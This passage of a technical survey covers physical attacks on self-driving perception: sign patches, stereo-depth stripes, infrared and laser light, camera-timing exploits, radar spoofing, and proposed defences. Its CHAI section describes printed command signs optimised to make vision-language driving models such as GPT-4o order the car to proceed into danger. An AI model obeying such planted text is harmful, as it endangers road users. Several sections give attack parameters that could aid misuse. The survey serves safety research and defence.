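Attacks on existing signs face a similar problem, since stickers over a number or an arrow cover what drivers look at. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a misreading attack that changes only a thin ring along the sign's edge. The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average, and additional loss terms match its colour and texture to the sign beneath.

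Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15 degrees. They cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly. The attack succeeded against the classifier used to compute it in 78.3% of photographs, and against the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate varied little with angle but fell with distance.

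These distances are short, although the small prints partly make up for this. A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, so at 1.5 metres it looks as large as a 60-centimetre sign does at about 4.3 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 4.3 metres in about 0.3 seconds. Because of the crop, the classifier also never had to find the sign, so the objection Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 remains unanswered for edge patches.

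### Stripes that mislead stereo depth

A printed pattern can also change where an object seems to be. Some vehicles and robots measure depth with a stereo camera, two cameras mounted side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called disparity. The distance is then

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and d the disparity. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.2 metres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. On a repeating pattern, however, the software may match one stripe to its neighbour. If that adds 5 pixels to the disparity, the object appears to be 8 metres away; if it removes 5, the object appears to be 13.3 metres away. The same mismatch pushes an object farther back than it pulls it forward, because distance depends on the inverse of disparity.

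Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the error in a stereo camera's depth estimate, without having to be computed against a neural network. The weakness affected two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in an open driving framework.

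In that driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle rather than printing it, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). A projector can switch the pattern on for half a second, while a print stays in view and gives the software many frames to recover. Ordinary objects such as fences also have repeating patterns, and Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research, warns that the same error can occur without an attacker.

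An earlier paper, *DepthVanish*, reports that repeated computed textures mislead stereo models in digital tests but perform poorly as physical patches, and that regular gaps between the textures make them much more effective. The results of Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that the spacing of the pattern may matter more than its exact texture. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) cover an object's surface with camouflage instead of adding a flat patch.

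Existing defences did not stop the stripes. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose detecting them from the matching software's similarity scores. On a normal surface one match fits clearly best, but on a repeating pattern several fit about equally well, so the software can flag the ambiguity and reject the depth estimate. An attacker who knows about this check might design a pattern in which one false match fits slightly better than the others, so a convincing test of the defence would have to include such a pattern.

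### Signs read as instructions

The attacks above all cause perception errors, in which the model reports a wrong object or distance. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", instead uses a written message that the model reads correctly and then follows. The attack works on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In DriveLM, a research system for driving, such a model answers a series of questions about six camera images, ending with what the car should do. Burbano and colleagues put these questions to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5.

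Holding up a sign with a command on it doesn't always work. With one colour scheme, GPT-4o ignored a sign reading "Proceed" and stopped for pedestrians, but with another it drove on. The attack therefore searches over wording and appearance together:

maximise over π: the number of images i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

The variable π holds the sign's words and colours, g pastes the sign into image Iᵢ, f is the driving model with its standing instructions p, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants. Trying every phrase in every colour would take too many queries, so Burbano and colleagues split the search into two parts.

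In the first stage, another language model proposes short phrases. The program pastes each phrase into several images in high-contrast colours, records how often the driving model obeys it, and returns the results to the language model to improve its next proposal. This stage produces a list of at most ten phrases. The second stage searches for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It draws combinations at random, keeps the most successful, makes similar ones more likely to be drawn, and repeats.

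Choosing the phrase and optimising its colours both contribute to the attack's success. When the goal was to make GPT-4o proceed, listed phrases in plain colours succeeded in 66.2% of trials, a random phrase with optimised colours in 58.3%, and the full search in 84.2%. The attack is black-box because the search uses only the model's answers, but the attacker still has to know the model's standing instructions and be able to query the same model beforehand.

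The reported 81.8% success rate with DriveLM comes from tests of GPT-4o on recorded nuScenes images, with the sign inserted by software. It measures only the choice of command, since no car drove. The rate was almost the same on images that the search had not used (first two rows below). For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and used a miniature robotic car with a second one blocking its path, so the correct command was to stop. Each trial was a photograph from the car's camera, with the position and lighting varied.

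| Test | Model | Attacker's command, no sign | Attacker's command, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM questions, new recorded images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM questions, new recorded images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Miniature car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Miniature car, sign at the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
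| Miniature car, sign at the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the recorded images, InternVL2.5 gave the dangerous command in a third of cases even without a sign, so the attack added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was more reliable without a sign but also more likely to follow one, probably because it reads text better. In one miniature-car trial, its written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. For the trials without an attack, Burbano and colleagues removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank board in the same place would have been a better control because it would have isolated the effect of the words.

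These results do not carry over directly to cars on sale. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* notes that the tests used general-purpose language models, while production cars rely on proprietary and often more specialised vision systems. A conventional sign detector assigns labels from a fixed list, and a board reading "proceed" matches none of them. Production cars may also have separate emergency braking, whereas the language model alone determined the command in these tests. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, therefore treats the attack as a warning to carmakers adopting models that can read and reason about a scene.

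Training a model specifically for driving might help, but Burbano and colleagues did not test this and doubt that it would be enough alone. A car also cannot ignore all text outside official signs, because road workers give safety instructions on handheld boards. The model has to check whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation and reject, for example, any command to drive into an occupied crossing.

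### Checking a detection against its surroundings and earlier frames

Defences for ordinary detectors also rely on the idea that a detection should fit the rest of the scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network for each type of object to learn its usual surroundings. A detection that fits its surroundings poorly triggers an alarm. On two general image collections, the method separated attacked from clean detections with a score above 0.95 in most cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

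An attacker can respond to context checks by choosing a false label that is consistent with the other objects in the scene. The attacks in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) did this, and they evaded context checks significantly more often than attacks that ignored context. An attacker who puts up a poster can also choose its location, such as placing a false stop sign beside a junction, where it looks less suspicious than in the middle of a motorway.

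Other checks, such as ContraNet, test whether an object looks like the label the model gave it. Ma and colleagues found that ContraNet caught their generated signs without text but missed those with text, even when people might not be able to read it. They also tested programs that find and remove patches. NutNet, the most effective at stopping the attack, cut its success rate to 44% of trials, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With a milder program, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded in 83% of trials.

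Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, detected false labels by comparing each object's label with its movement over several frames. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian, the "pedestrian" still moves and changes size like a car. To evade the check, an attacker has to falsify the shape and position of the bounding box across many frames as well as the label. The method detected 99% of attacks adapted in this way, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a car that meets 200 objects in an hour would raise about ten false alarms, which would be a nuisance in traffic. The check is also of little use for road signs, because stop signs and speed-limit signs both stand still and movement can't reveal that one has been mistaken for the other.

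Combining the readings of successive frames helps only when an attack fails often enough. In the RP2 drive, with 84.8% of frames wrong, a majority vote would still have returned the speed limit. Remembering signs detected in earlier frames weakens an intermittent hiding attack but can help an appearing attack, because a false sign may then need to succeed only briefly. For this reason, Ma and colleagues argue that their stop sign could fool a complete recognition system at night even though it worked in only 47.8% of frames. Requiring several detections before accepting a sign would reduce the risk from brief false signs but delay recognition of real ones.

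### Known models, chosen light and slow approaches

In most of these experiments, the researchers computed the pattern on a model they could inspect and tested it on the same model. When they also tested it on other models, the results ranged from near-perfect transfer for some generated signs to a loss of more than a third for edge patches. Most of the other sign detectors and classifiers were also public research models, often trained on the same data, so a carmaker's detector may differ from them more than they differ from one another. Ma and colleagues, however, also drove two production vehicles past the generated signs and reported success in 97% of passes.

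The researchers also chose when and where to test. Ji and colleagues worked only in daylight. Ma and colleagues ran their night test at about 80 lux, which is brighter than ordinary street lighting, and the false stop sign's success rate still fell by almost half from its daytime level. The researchers gave little attention to rain, dirt and headlight glare in the physical tests. Burbano and colleagues added rain to their images with a filter.

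These tests also don't cover high speeds. Eykholt and colleagues drove at no more than 32 km/h on a straight track, and the edge-patch and miniature-car tests used individual photographs. At 32 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 100 frames over the last 30 metres before a sign. At 100 km/h it records about 32, with more motion blur in each. A success rate over 100 frames from one drive is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the frames all show the same print on the same road in the same light. Repeating the drive with new prints on other days would show how much the rate varies, both for signs and for printed patterns on the road surface, which researchers have mostly studied for their effect on steering.

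## Experiments with light, sound and electromagnetic interference on cameras

In a camera, a lens gathers light, a sensor collects it for a set exposure time, circuits read the sensor row by row, and a processor merges and corrects the result. An attacker who disturbs one of these stages can alter the image without sticking anything to a sign, and can often switch the disturbance off. As in experiments with printed patterns, researchers usually record the disturbed images and run recognition models on them afterwards.

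### Visible light on signs

A projector can put a computed pattern on a stop sign without stickers. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues presented this method in 2021 in *SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"). The attacker can turn the pattern on as a car approaches and off once it has passed, though people can see it while it is on. A projector only adds light, so the colour that reaches the camera also depends on the sign's paint. SLAP therefore needs a separate model of how projected colours look on each kind of sign, as Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues point out in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025).

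Daylight weakens a projected pattern. If a projector adds 500 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) to part of a sign at dusk, when other sources provide 100 lux, that part receives six times as much light as the rest. With 1,000 lux of other light, it receives one and a half times as much, and with 10,000 lux, a common level on a bright day, only 5% more. Researchers have also tested production vehicles with projections of an entire false sign or pedestrian.

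Two other methods use light already present on the road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. In another, retroreflective patches, which send light back towards its source, changed the reading at night when a car's own headlights lit them.

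### Infrared light

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks this light, because it would otherwise appear in the image as a false colour, often purple or magenta.

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser at road signs so that its reflection formed a bright spot in the camera image. Using only the sign-recognition model's output, they searched for a spot position, size and strength that lowered its confidence. Any wrong label or missed sign counted as a success. Indoors, 3 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in every trial on stop and speed-limit signs. In tests on sign classifiers, it also succeeded in every trial with all four cameras, including two automotive ones.

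Randomly placed spots, used as a control, succeeded in at most 20% of trials against stop signs, but in 10% to 100% of trials against speed-limit signs, depending on the model. Searching for a good position therefore mattered most for stop signs, while some models misread speed limits almost wherever the spot fell. A spot computed for the detector YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked in every trial at that distance and in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted for printed patterns in 2017. Other detectors failed at all four distances.

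A single spot of light gives the attacker little control over which wrong label the classifier outputs. Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film to project a pattern of squares, which can make the classifier output a sign the attacker has chosen. They placed the lamp 2 metres from the sign and a Raspberry Pi camera without an infrared filter 4 to 9 metres away, in about 1,000 lux. Averaged over several kinds of misreading, the success rate exceeded 90% at almost every camera position. In a separate indoor test with an automotive camera, nine of ten patterns worked.

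Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted spinning blades with infrared lamps in front of signs. The blades move too fast for people to see clearly, but a camera with a long enough exposure records the lamps as a bright disc or sectors of one. With the lamps off, the sign-recognition models read nearly all the signs correctly, so the blades were not the main cause of the errors.

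Kühr and colleagues tested 12 models at distances of 5 to 20 metres. One classifier misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. Most of the others read it correctly at 5 metres but failed farther away. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about a third of a second, so a correct reading at that point may come too late.

All three teams also filmed signs from a moving car. The success rates below are shares of video frames.

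| Test | Setting | Approach | Successful frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, laser spot | Outdoors, day and night | From 12 m at 5 to 13 km/h | 80% to 100% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, lamp and film | Outdoors, daylight | From 30 m at 10 and 30 km/h | 80% to 99% |
| Kühr and colleagues, spinning display | Indoor car park | From 30 m at up to 10 km/h | 23% to 98% |

The range for the spinning display covers seven models over five drives. With the same sign and display, one model was fooled in 23% of frames on one drive and 60% on another, so a single drive would have given a misleading estimate for that model.

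In one of Zimmer and colleagues' videos, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 162 of 163 frames, so a vote over successive frames would not have corrected it. However, they had cropped each frame to the sign, so Lu and colleagues' objection to the first sticker test also applies here.

### Infrared-blocking filters and software checks

An infrared-blocking filter removes the light on which these attacks depend. Kühr and colleagues tested this by photographing their display with and without a filter, using the same type of sensor. Both classifiers misclassified every image taken without the filter but correctly classified every image taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%.

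The filter also removes light that a car can use at night. Zimmer and colleagues add that it can make lane markings harder to detect, and that cost is another reason to leave it out. Carmakers rarely disclose which cameras have filters, but to Sato and colleagues' knowledge, those in the Tesla Model 3 do not. A filter does not protect against visible light. When Kühr and colleagues replaced the infrared lamps with coloured ones, blue, cyan and magenta discs prevented recognition of a stop sign in every frame at 5 to 20 metres.

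Software can instead look for traces that infrared light leaves in the image. Laser light reflected from a rough surface forms speckle, a fine pattern of bright and dark dots. Sato and colleagues combined a search for speckle with a check for false colours and tested the combination on 300 images. It detected 98% of attacks by day and 92% at night, with false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.7%. At 30 frames a second, the night-time rate would produce about two false alarms a second while a sign is in view. The attacks that use lamps instead of lasers do not produce strong speckle, so this check is unlikely to catch them.

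Kühr and colleagues tried to detect attacks by looking for the magenta fringe that their display left around overexposed areas. This check raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but it found between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test. The fringe's colour depends on the sensor, so each camera would need its own version of the check.

As a defense, Zimmer and colleagues counted the separate shapes on a sign, because the squares projected in their attack add many edges. This cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera, but the attack still succeeded in 25% of images with a moving camera, probably because distant signs are too small to divide into shapes reliably.

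PatchCleanser, a certified defence based on masked copies of the image, did worse in simulated tests by Sato and colleagues, certifying a wrong label in 33.5% of cases on average across clean and attacked signs. Masking part of a "3" can make 35 look like 85, and when several masks hide the same detail, the copies may agree on the wrong number. The guarantee requires a correct reading under every pair of masks, so speed limit signs often don't qualify for it.

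### Lenses, scratches and film

Attackers can also change the camera's own optics. *LensAttack* does this by placing an extra lens in front of the camera to mislead software that estimates distance from a single image. Such software relies partly on how large an object looks. For an object of real height H that is h pixels tall in the image,

Z = fH/h

where f is again the focal length in pixels and Z the distance. A lens that multiplies the height in the image by m changes the estimate to Z/m. If m is 0.8, a car 20 metres ahead appears to be 25 metres away, which could delay braking. If m is 1.25, it appears to be only 16 metres away. A trained network also uses other cues, such as where an object meets the road, so its error may differ from this simple calculation.

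Damage to a lens can have a similar effect without anything being added to the camera. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) study attacks that use lens scratches. They criticise earlier work on camera stickers and added optics for treating the change to the image mainly as a designed overlay, without explicitly modelling physical imperfections.

A team from Munich instead put tape over the sensor, which it calls a perspective-shift attack. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car, but that both cameras and LiDAR units are accessible from outside. He also doubts that owners check their sensors for tape.

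Tamper detection software could look for marks, such as a scratch or piece of tape, that stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Dirt and raindrops also do this, so the software might prompt for lens cleaning before it treats a mark as an attack. An extra lens may leave no visible mark, but it changes the apparent size of everything in the image. If the camera's view includes part of the car's own bonnet, the software could compare the bonnet's apparent size with a stored value. It could also compare the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead with radar's measurement. These checks would need testing with real lenses and film, including how often temperature changes or a slightly displaced camera trigger false alarms.

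### Reading the image row by row

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the sensor one after another. A short flash therefore affects only some of the rows and appears as a stripe. If a camera reads 1,080 rows in 16 milliseconds, each row starts about 15 microseconds after the one above it. The number of rows that a flash reaches is roughly

rows = (flash length + exposure time) / time per row

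A 1-millisecond flash reaches about 67 rows with a very short exposure and about 405 with a 5-millisecond exposure, because many more rows are collecting light when the flash occurs. The stripe is therefore sharper in bright surroundings, where exposures are short, but the brighter daylight also makes the flash stand out less.

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan and colleagues (2022) used this effect against traffic-light recognition. They aimed laser pulses at the camera to tint the rows containing the traffic light, which could make software mistake red for green. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the effect to road signs in an attack called GhostStripe. According to Gupta and Passerone, its lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, but the camera records stripes across the sign.

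The attacker has to keep the stripe in the right place from frame to frame. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the interval between flashes is off by a tenth of a percent, the timing error grows by 33 microseconds with each frame, which moves the stripe by about two rows. After one second the stripe has moved 67 rows, its own width in the short-exposure example.

Randomised exposure timing makes this harder still. If the camera shifts the start of each frame by a random amount of up to 2 milliseconds, the stripe can land anywhere within a range of 135 rows. A traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres across and 30 metres away may occupy only ten rows, and a 67-row stripe would cover it completely in fewer than half the frames. Longer flashes would cover it more often but tint more of the image, making the attack easier to detect. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once,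 would not record stripes, though a flash could still brighten the whole image.

### Merging several exposures

A single exposure often can't capture both a dark road and bright headlights. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths and merge them, a technique known as temporal high dynamic range, or HDR. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in dark areas. The merging software is designed for lighting that stays the same from one exposure to the next.

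Pulsed light breaks the assumption that a camera's exposures all record the same scene. For example, if a camera takes exposures of 50, 6.25 and 0.8 milliseconds under a lamp that flashes for 1 millisecond every 10 milliseconds, the longest exposure always collects 5 milliseconds of flashes, while the shortest misses them completely about 82% of the time. The merged image may then be too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the camera's software.

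*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) tested pulsed light on seven cameras in a dimly lit room, with the lamp 2 metres away. It compared the pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, a third of the frames were at least 80% darker in both comparisons. Pulsed light also made the Wyze camera switch to its low-visibility mode in all ten trials, while steady light and random flashing did not in any trial. Three other cameras mainly produced brighter images under pulsed light than under steady light.

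One of the seven cameras did not merge exposures, but pulsed light still darkened 27% to 30% of its frames by at least half. Only 1% to 6% of its frames darkened by 80% or more. Merging therefore doesn't explain every disturbance, so a brightness change alone is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than the iPhone and Wyze results.

The eighth camera platform that Domeke and colleagues tested was a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car. They placed the lamp 3 metres directly in front of the camera. The part of the image showing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background, although glare and a dark band hid part of the road. Without the attack, OpenPilot's screen showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but it showed no path during the attack.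 Because the car stayed parked and OpenPilot's internal data were not recorded, we cannot tell from the missing path whether a moving car would have braked.

As a defence, Domeke and colleagues rejected any exposure whose brightness differed too much from a reference, then merged the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, this removed the altered exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. The conditions were favourable because the simulation always altered only the longest of the three exposures. On a real road, an ambulance's flashing lights might also cause a rejection. The prototype took 109 milliseconds to process each set of exposures, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second.

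Domeke and colleagues also suggest randomly shifting the exposure timing, but they did not test this. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by recording bright and dark areas at the same time instead of in successive exposures.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Some cameras use motion sensors to correct for shaking. *Poltergeist* (2021) describes how sound can make these sensors vibrate and report movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image. During an exposure of t seconds, a false rotation of ω radians per second smears the image by about

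b = fωt

pixels, with f as before. If f is 1,000, the false rotation is 1 radian per second (57 degrees) and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the smear is 10 pixels long. A pedestrian half a metre wide is also 10 pixels wide at a distance of 50 metres, so the blur could spread their outline over twice its normal width. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, as in bright daylight, the smear would be only 1 pixel.

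The attack requires a camera whose stabilisation responds to a vulnerable motion sensor, and a camera fixed behind a windscreen may not have such stabilisation. Sound-absorbing material around the sensor would weaken the vibration. Software could also compare the sensor's readings with those from the car's other motion sensors, although the same sound might affect them too. Researchers have simulated this kind of blur in tests of camera-radar models and in driving simulators.

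Electromagnetic interference can alter the image after the sensor has recorded it. *GlitchHiker* (2023) uses a nearby transmitter to induce unwanted voltages in the connection that carries image data from the sensor to the processor. The voltages damage the data, which can then appear as coloured strips like those Liao and colleagues added to recorded driving images. The danger on the road depends partly on how far from the camera the transmitter can be and still cause this damage.

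Metal shielding and a short, well-grounded cable reduce the voltage that reaches the connection. The sensor can also send a check value calculated from the data in each row. The processor recalculates this value on arrival and can discard the row if the two differ. This prevents the software from treating false colours as real, but a strong enough attack could still leave the car without usable images. A useful test of shielding would therefore report the distance and transmitter strength at which the shielding fails, ideally with the camera installed in a car, because the car's metal body also blocks some interference.

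### Moving cars, sunlight and range

An attacker using a narrow beam has to keep it aimed closely at the moving camera. If the attacker stands 5 metres to the side of a car's path, and the car is 20 metres away along the road and travelling at 50 km/h, the camera crosses a fixed beam 10 centimetres wide in about 0.03 seconds, the time between two frames. Sato and colleagues call this need for continuous aiming a major obstacle for *Rolling Colors* and similar attacks. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) likewise note that earlier laser attacks were hard to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment.

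Aiming light at a sign avoids the tracking problem because the sign stays still. Sato and colleagues' attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign and failed completely beyond that, because the beam spread and the spot lost its shape. That limit applies to the laser's distance from the sign, and their moving car started only 12 metres from the sign.

A wide beam also needs less tracking, but its light weakens quickly with distance. A lamp that spreads its light evenly delivers a hundredth as much at 30 metres as at 3. In Domeke and colleagues' simulation of pulsed light, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. Their test on a parked car used a distance of 3 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about 0.2 seconds.

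Most attacks that add light have been tested in surroundings much dimmer than a sunny road. Sato and colleagues measured 982 lux in their daytime test and moved the laser to within 1.5 metres of the sign so that the beam could safely be strong enough. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, attempts to make German speed-limit signs read as 20 km/h succeeded 92% of the time at 2,000 lux but only 41% at 4,000 lux. The spinning display cannot work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure is too short to record a full turn of the blades. Pulsed light had little effect in simulated daylight, even at 2 metres.

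Altered lenses and film travel with the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome sunlight or follow a moving target. They can also affect every image until someone removes them, but the attacker first has to reach the car.

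## Radio experiments against automotive radar

Power is rarely the obstacle to attacking a car's radar, because the attacker's signal competes only with the radar's own echoes, which are very faint by the time they return, whereas light shone at a camera competes with daylight. The main difficulty is timing, because an error of 20 billionths of a second moves a ghost target by 3 metres.

### Why a weak transmitter can be enough

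A radar signal spreads out on its way to an object, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each leg weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the echo fades with the fourth power. An attacker's signal travels only one leg. If the attacker stands beside the object and transmits with the same power and the same kind of antenna as the radar, the two signals arrive in the ratio

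direct signal / echo = 4πR²/σ

where R is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, an area that describes how strongly the object reflects. For an object of 10 square metres at 50 metres, the direct signal is about 3,100 times stronger, or 35 decibels (on this scale, every 10 decibels is a factor of ten). The attacker could match the echo with a three-thousandth of the radar's power. A more reflective object narrows the gap. For a mid-sized car, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, assume a typical cross-section of about 32 square metres, which gives a ratio of about 1,000 at the same distance.

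Too much power can spoil the attack. In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) got their best results near the lowest power setting they tried. To be convincing, a ghost's signal must also strengthen as the ghost approaches, as a real echo would. If the ghost moves from 50 metres to 25, its signal must become 16 times stronger.

### False distance and false speed

Radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo. An extra delay of Δt adds cΔt/2 to the measured distance, so 100 nanoseconds add 15 metres. An attacker can in principle create a ghost object farther away than its own transmitter by receiving a chirp, waiting and sending back a copy.

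To make a ghost appear nearer to the radar than the attacker is, the attacker must predict the radar's next chirp. If the attacker is 60 metres from the radar and wants a ghost at 20 metres, the false echo must arrive 133 nanoseconds after the radar transmits. The false echo takes 200 nanoseconds to cover the 60 metres, so it must leave 67 nanoseconds before the radar transmits. This is possible because most radars repeat the same chirp at regular intervals, and an attacker who has observed a few can predict the next.

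In practice, slow equipment means that attackers must also predict the radar's signal to create ghosts farther away than their transmitter. The equipment in *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) took 1 to 3 microseconds to recognise a radar's signal. An immediate reply would have put the ghost at least 150 metres behind the transmitter, so the researchers sent the false signal during a later frame (a group of chirps that the radar processes together).

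The false chirp must also have nearly the same slope as the real one. Automotive radars filter out beat frequencies above about 10 to 20 MHz. If a radar with a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond keeps beat frequencies up to 15 MHz, a false chirp must arrive within half a microsecond of the radar's own. Most other signals produce higher beat frequencies and never reach the software.

To give the ghost a speed, the attacker shifts the phase of each false chirp slightly further than that of the one before. With the 4-millimetre wavelength and 40-microsecond chirp interval used earlier, an extra eighth of a turn per chirp produces a false speed of 6.25 metres per second. The attacker also has to measure and cancel any mismatch between its clock and the radar's. If the two clocks differ by a fraction ε, the mismatch alone adds a false speed of cε/2, which is 150 metres per second for one part in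 a million.

### From cables to a parking lot

The first experiments avoided most of these difficulties by connecting the attacker's device to the radar with a cable. Miura and colleagues (2019) and Nashimoto and colleagues (2021) used a cheap microcontroller to make a 24 GHz radar report a false distance. The radar used an older pattern of chirps that rise and then fall in frequency, and the attackers did not falsify its speed measurement. The distance and speed of a ghost made this way can therefore be inconsistent. If its distance shrinks by 10 metres in a second while its measured speed stays at zero, the radar's software could reject it.

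In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) removed the contradiction by controlling delay and phase together. They assumed an attacker in the car ahead who knows the radar's settings. In one scenario, the false echo imitated an emergency stop, with the distance falling from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds at a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared. In the other, the car ahead seemed to accelerate away. Over 15 runs of each scenario, the average measured speeds stayed close to the intended ones.

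The radios in this test exchanged signals at 1 GHz through 15-metre cables, with a fixed delay to represent 60 metres of road. There was no relative movement and no real echo from the attacker's car. Because its frequency sweep was narrow, the radar could separate objects only if they were more than 5 metres apart, and the distance errors were about that large. The experiment therefore confirms the method of setting distance and speed together but provides little evidence about an attack through the air.

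Sun and colleagues carried out their attack over the air. They put a 60 GHz radar on the roof of a Lincoln MKZ, drove the car through an open parking lot at about 16 km/h, and placed transmitters at the roadside. They then fed the radar's detections to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, to test its driving decisions. With a ghost object 13 metres ahead of a stationary car, Apollo's decision was to keep waiting after the traffic light had turned green. With a ghost 27 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, its decision was to brake hard. In these experiments, the team knew the radar's settings from its data sheet.

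They also falsified direction, which is harder. A radar normally places a ghost in the direction of the transmitter, so a single attacker at the roadside can't easily put one in the middle of the lane. Two transmitters can do this if the radar confuses their signals. Without synchronisation, the radar reported two separate ghosts with different speeds. With perfect synchronisation, and the transmitters 10 degrees to one side and 7 degrees to the other, it reported a single ghost between them, 4 degrees off centre on the 7-degree side. The paper's formula predicts the average of the two directions, 1.5 degrees on the 10-degree side, so it probably leaves out the effect of unequal power.

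Synchronising two radios this closely is impractical on a road, so Sun and colleagues had both transmitters send related noise, which misled the radar's direction-finding without precise timing. Raising the power of one transmitter moved the ghost from 3 to 7 degrees. The noise also drowned out the real object's echo, making this a shifting attack. At 40 metres, a shift of 6 degrees moves an obstacle about 4 metres sideways, roughly into the next lane. In the most dangerous scenario, Apollo accelerated towards a stationary obstacle that appeared on radar to be outside its path. The team concluded that the car would have crashed, but no collision took place.

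Ordean and Garcia moved the experiments to 77 GHz, the band that most car radars use. They set two identical radars 4 metres apart and used one to attack the other. Their first version synchronised the two by cable and worked poorly, because the clocks drifted apart and the attacking radar could not time its chirps finely enough. The second version used no synchronisation. The attacker knew the shape of the chirp and sent copies more often than the other radar sent its own, so some arrived while that radar was listening. Their arrival time shifted slightly from one chirp to the next, which made the ghosts move.

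This gave the attacker less control than a synchronised signal should. The ghosts in the published demonstration approached at 1.6 centimetres per second, far too slowly to resemble a braking car. The detection software was also unusually permissive. One of its two detectors had a false-alarm probability of 0.39 per tested distance, which makes it easier for a ghost to register.

### How added noise hides a real object

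The same permissive detector makes Ordean and Garcia's hiding attack more impressive, because the software should have reported even weak echoes. To see why it did not, one needs to know how a radar separates objects from background noise. The software compares each cell of its map of distances and speeds with the cells around it. In the most common version, cell averaging, it reports an object if

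y > α · average(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here y is the strength in the tested cell, x₁ to xₙ are the strengths in the surrounding cells, and α sets how much stronger than its surroundings an echo must be. Suppose an object's cell has a strength of 100, each surrounding cell has a strength of 2, and α is 10. The threshold is 20, so the radar reports the object. If an attacker adds 13 to every cell, the surrounding cells rise to 15 and the threshold to 150. The object's cell rises to only 113, so the radar no longer reports the object, even though its echo is as strong as before.

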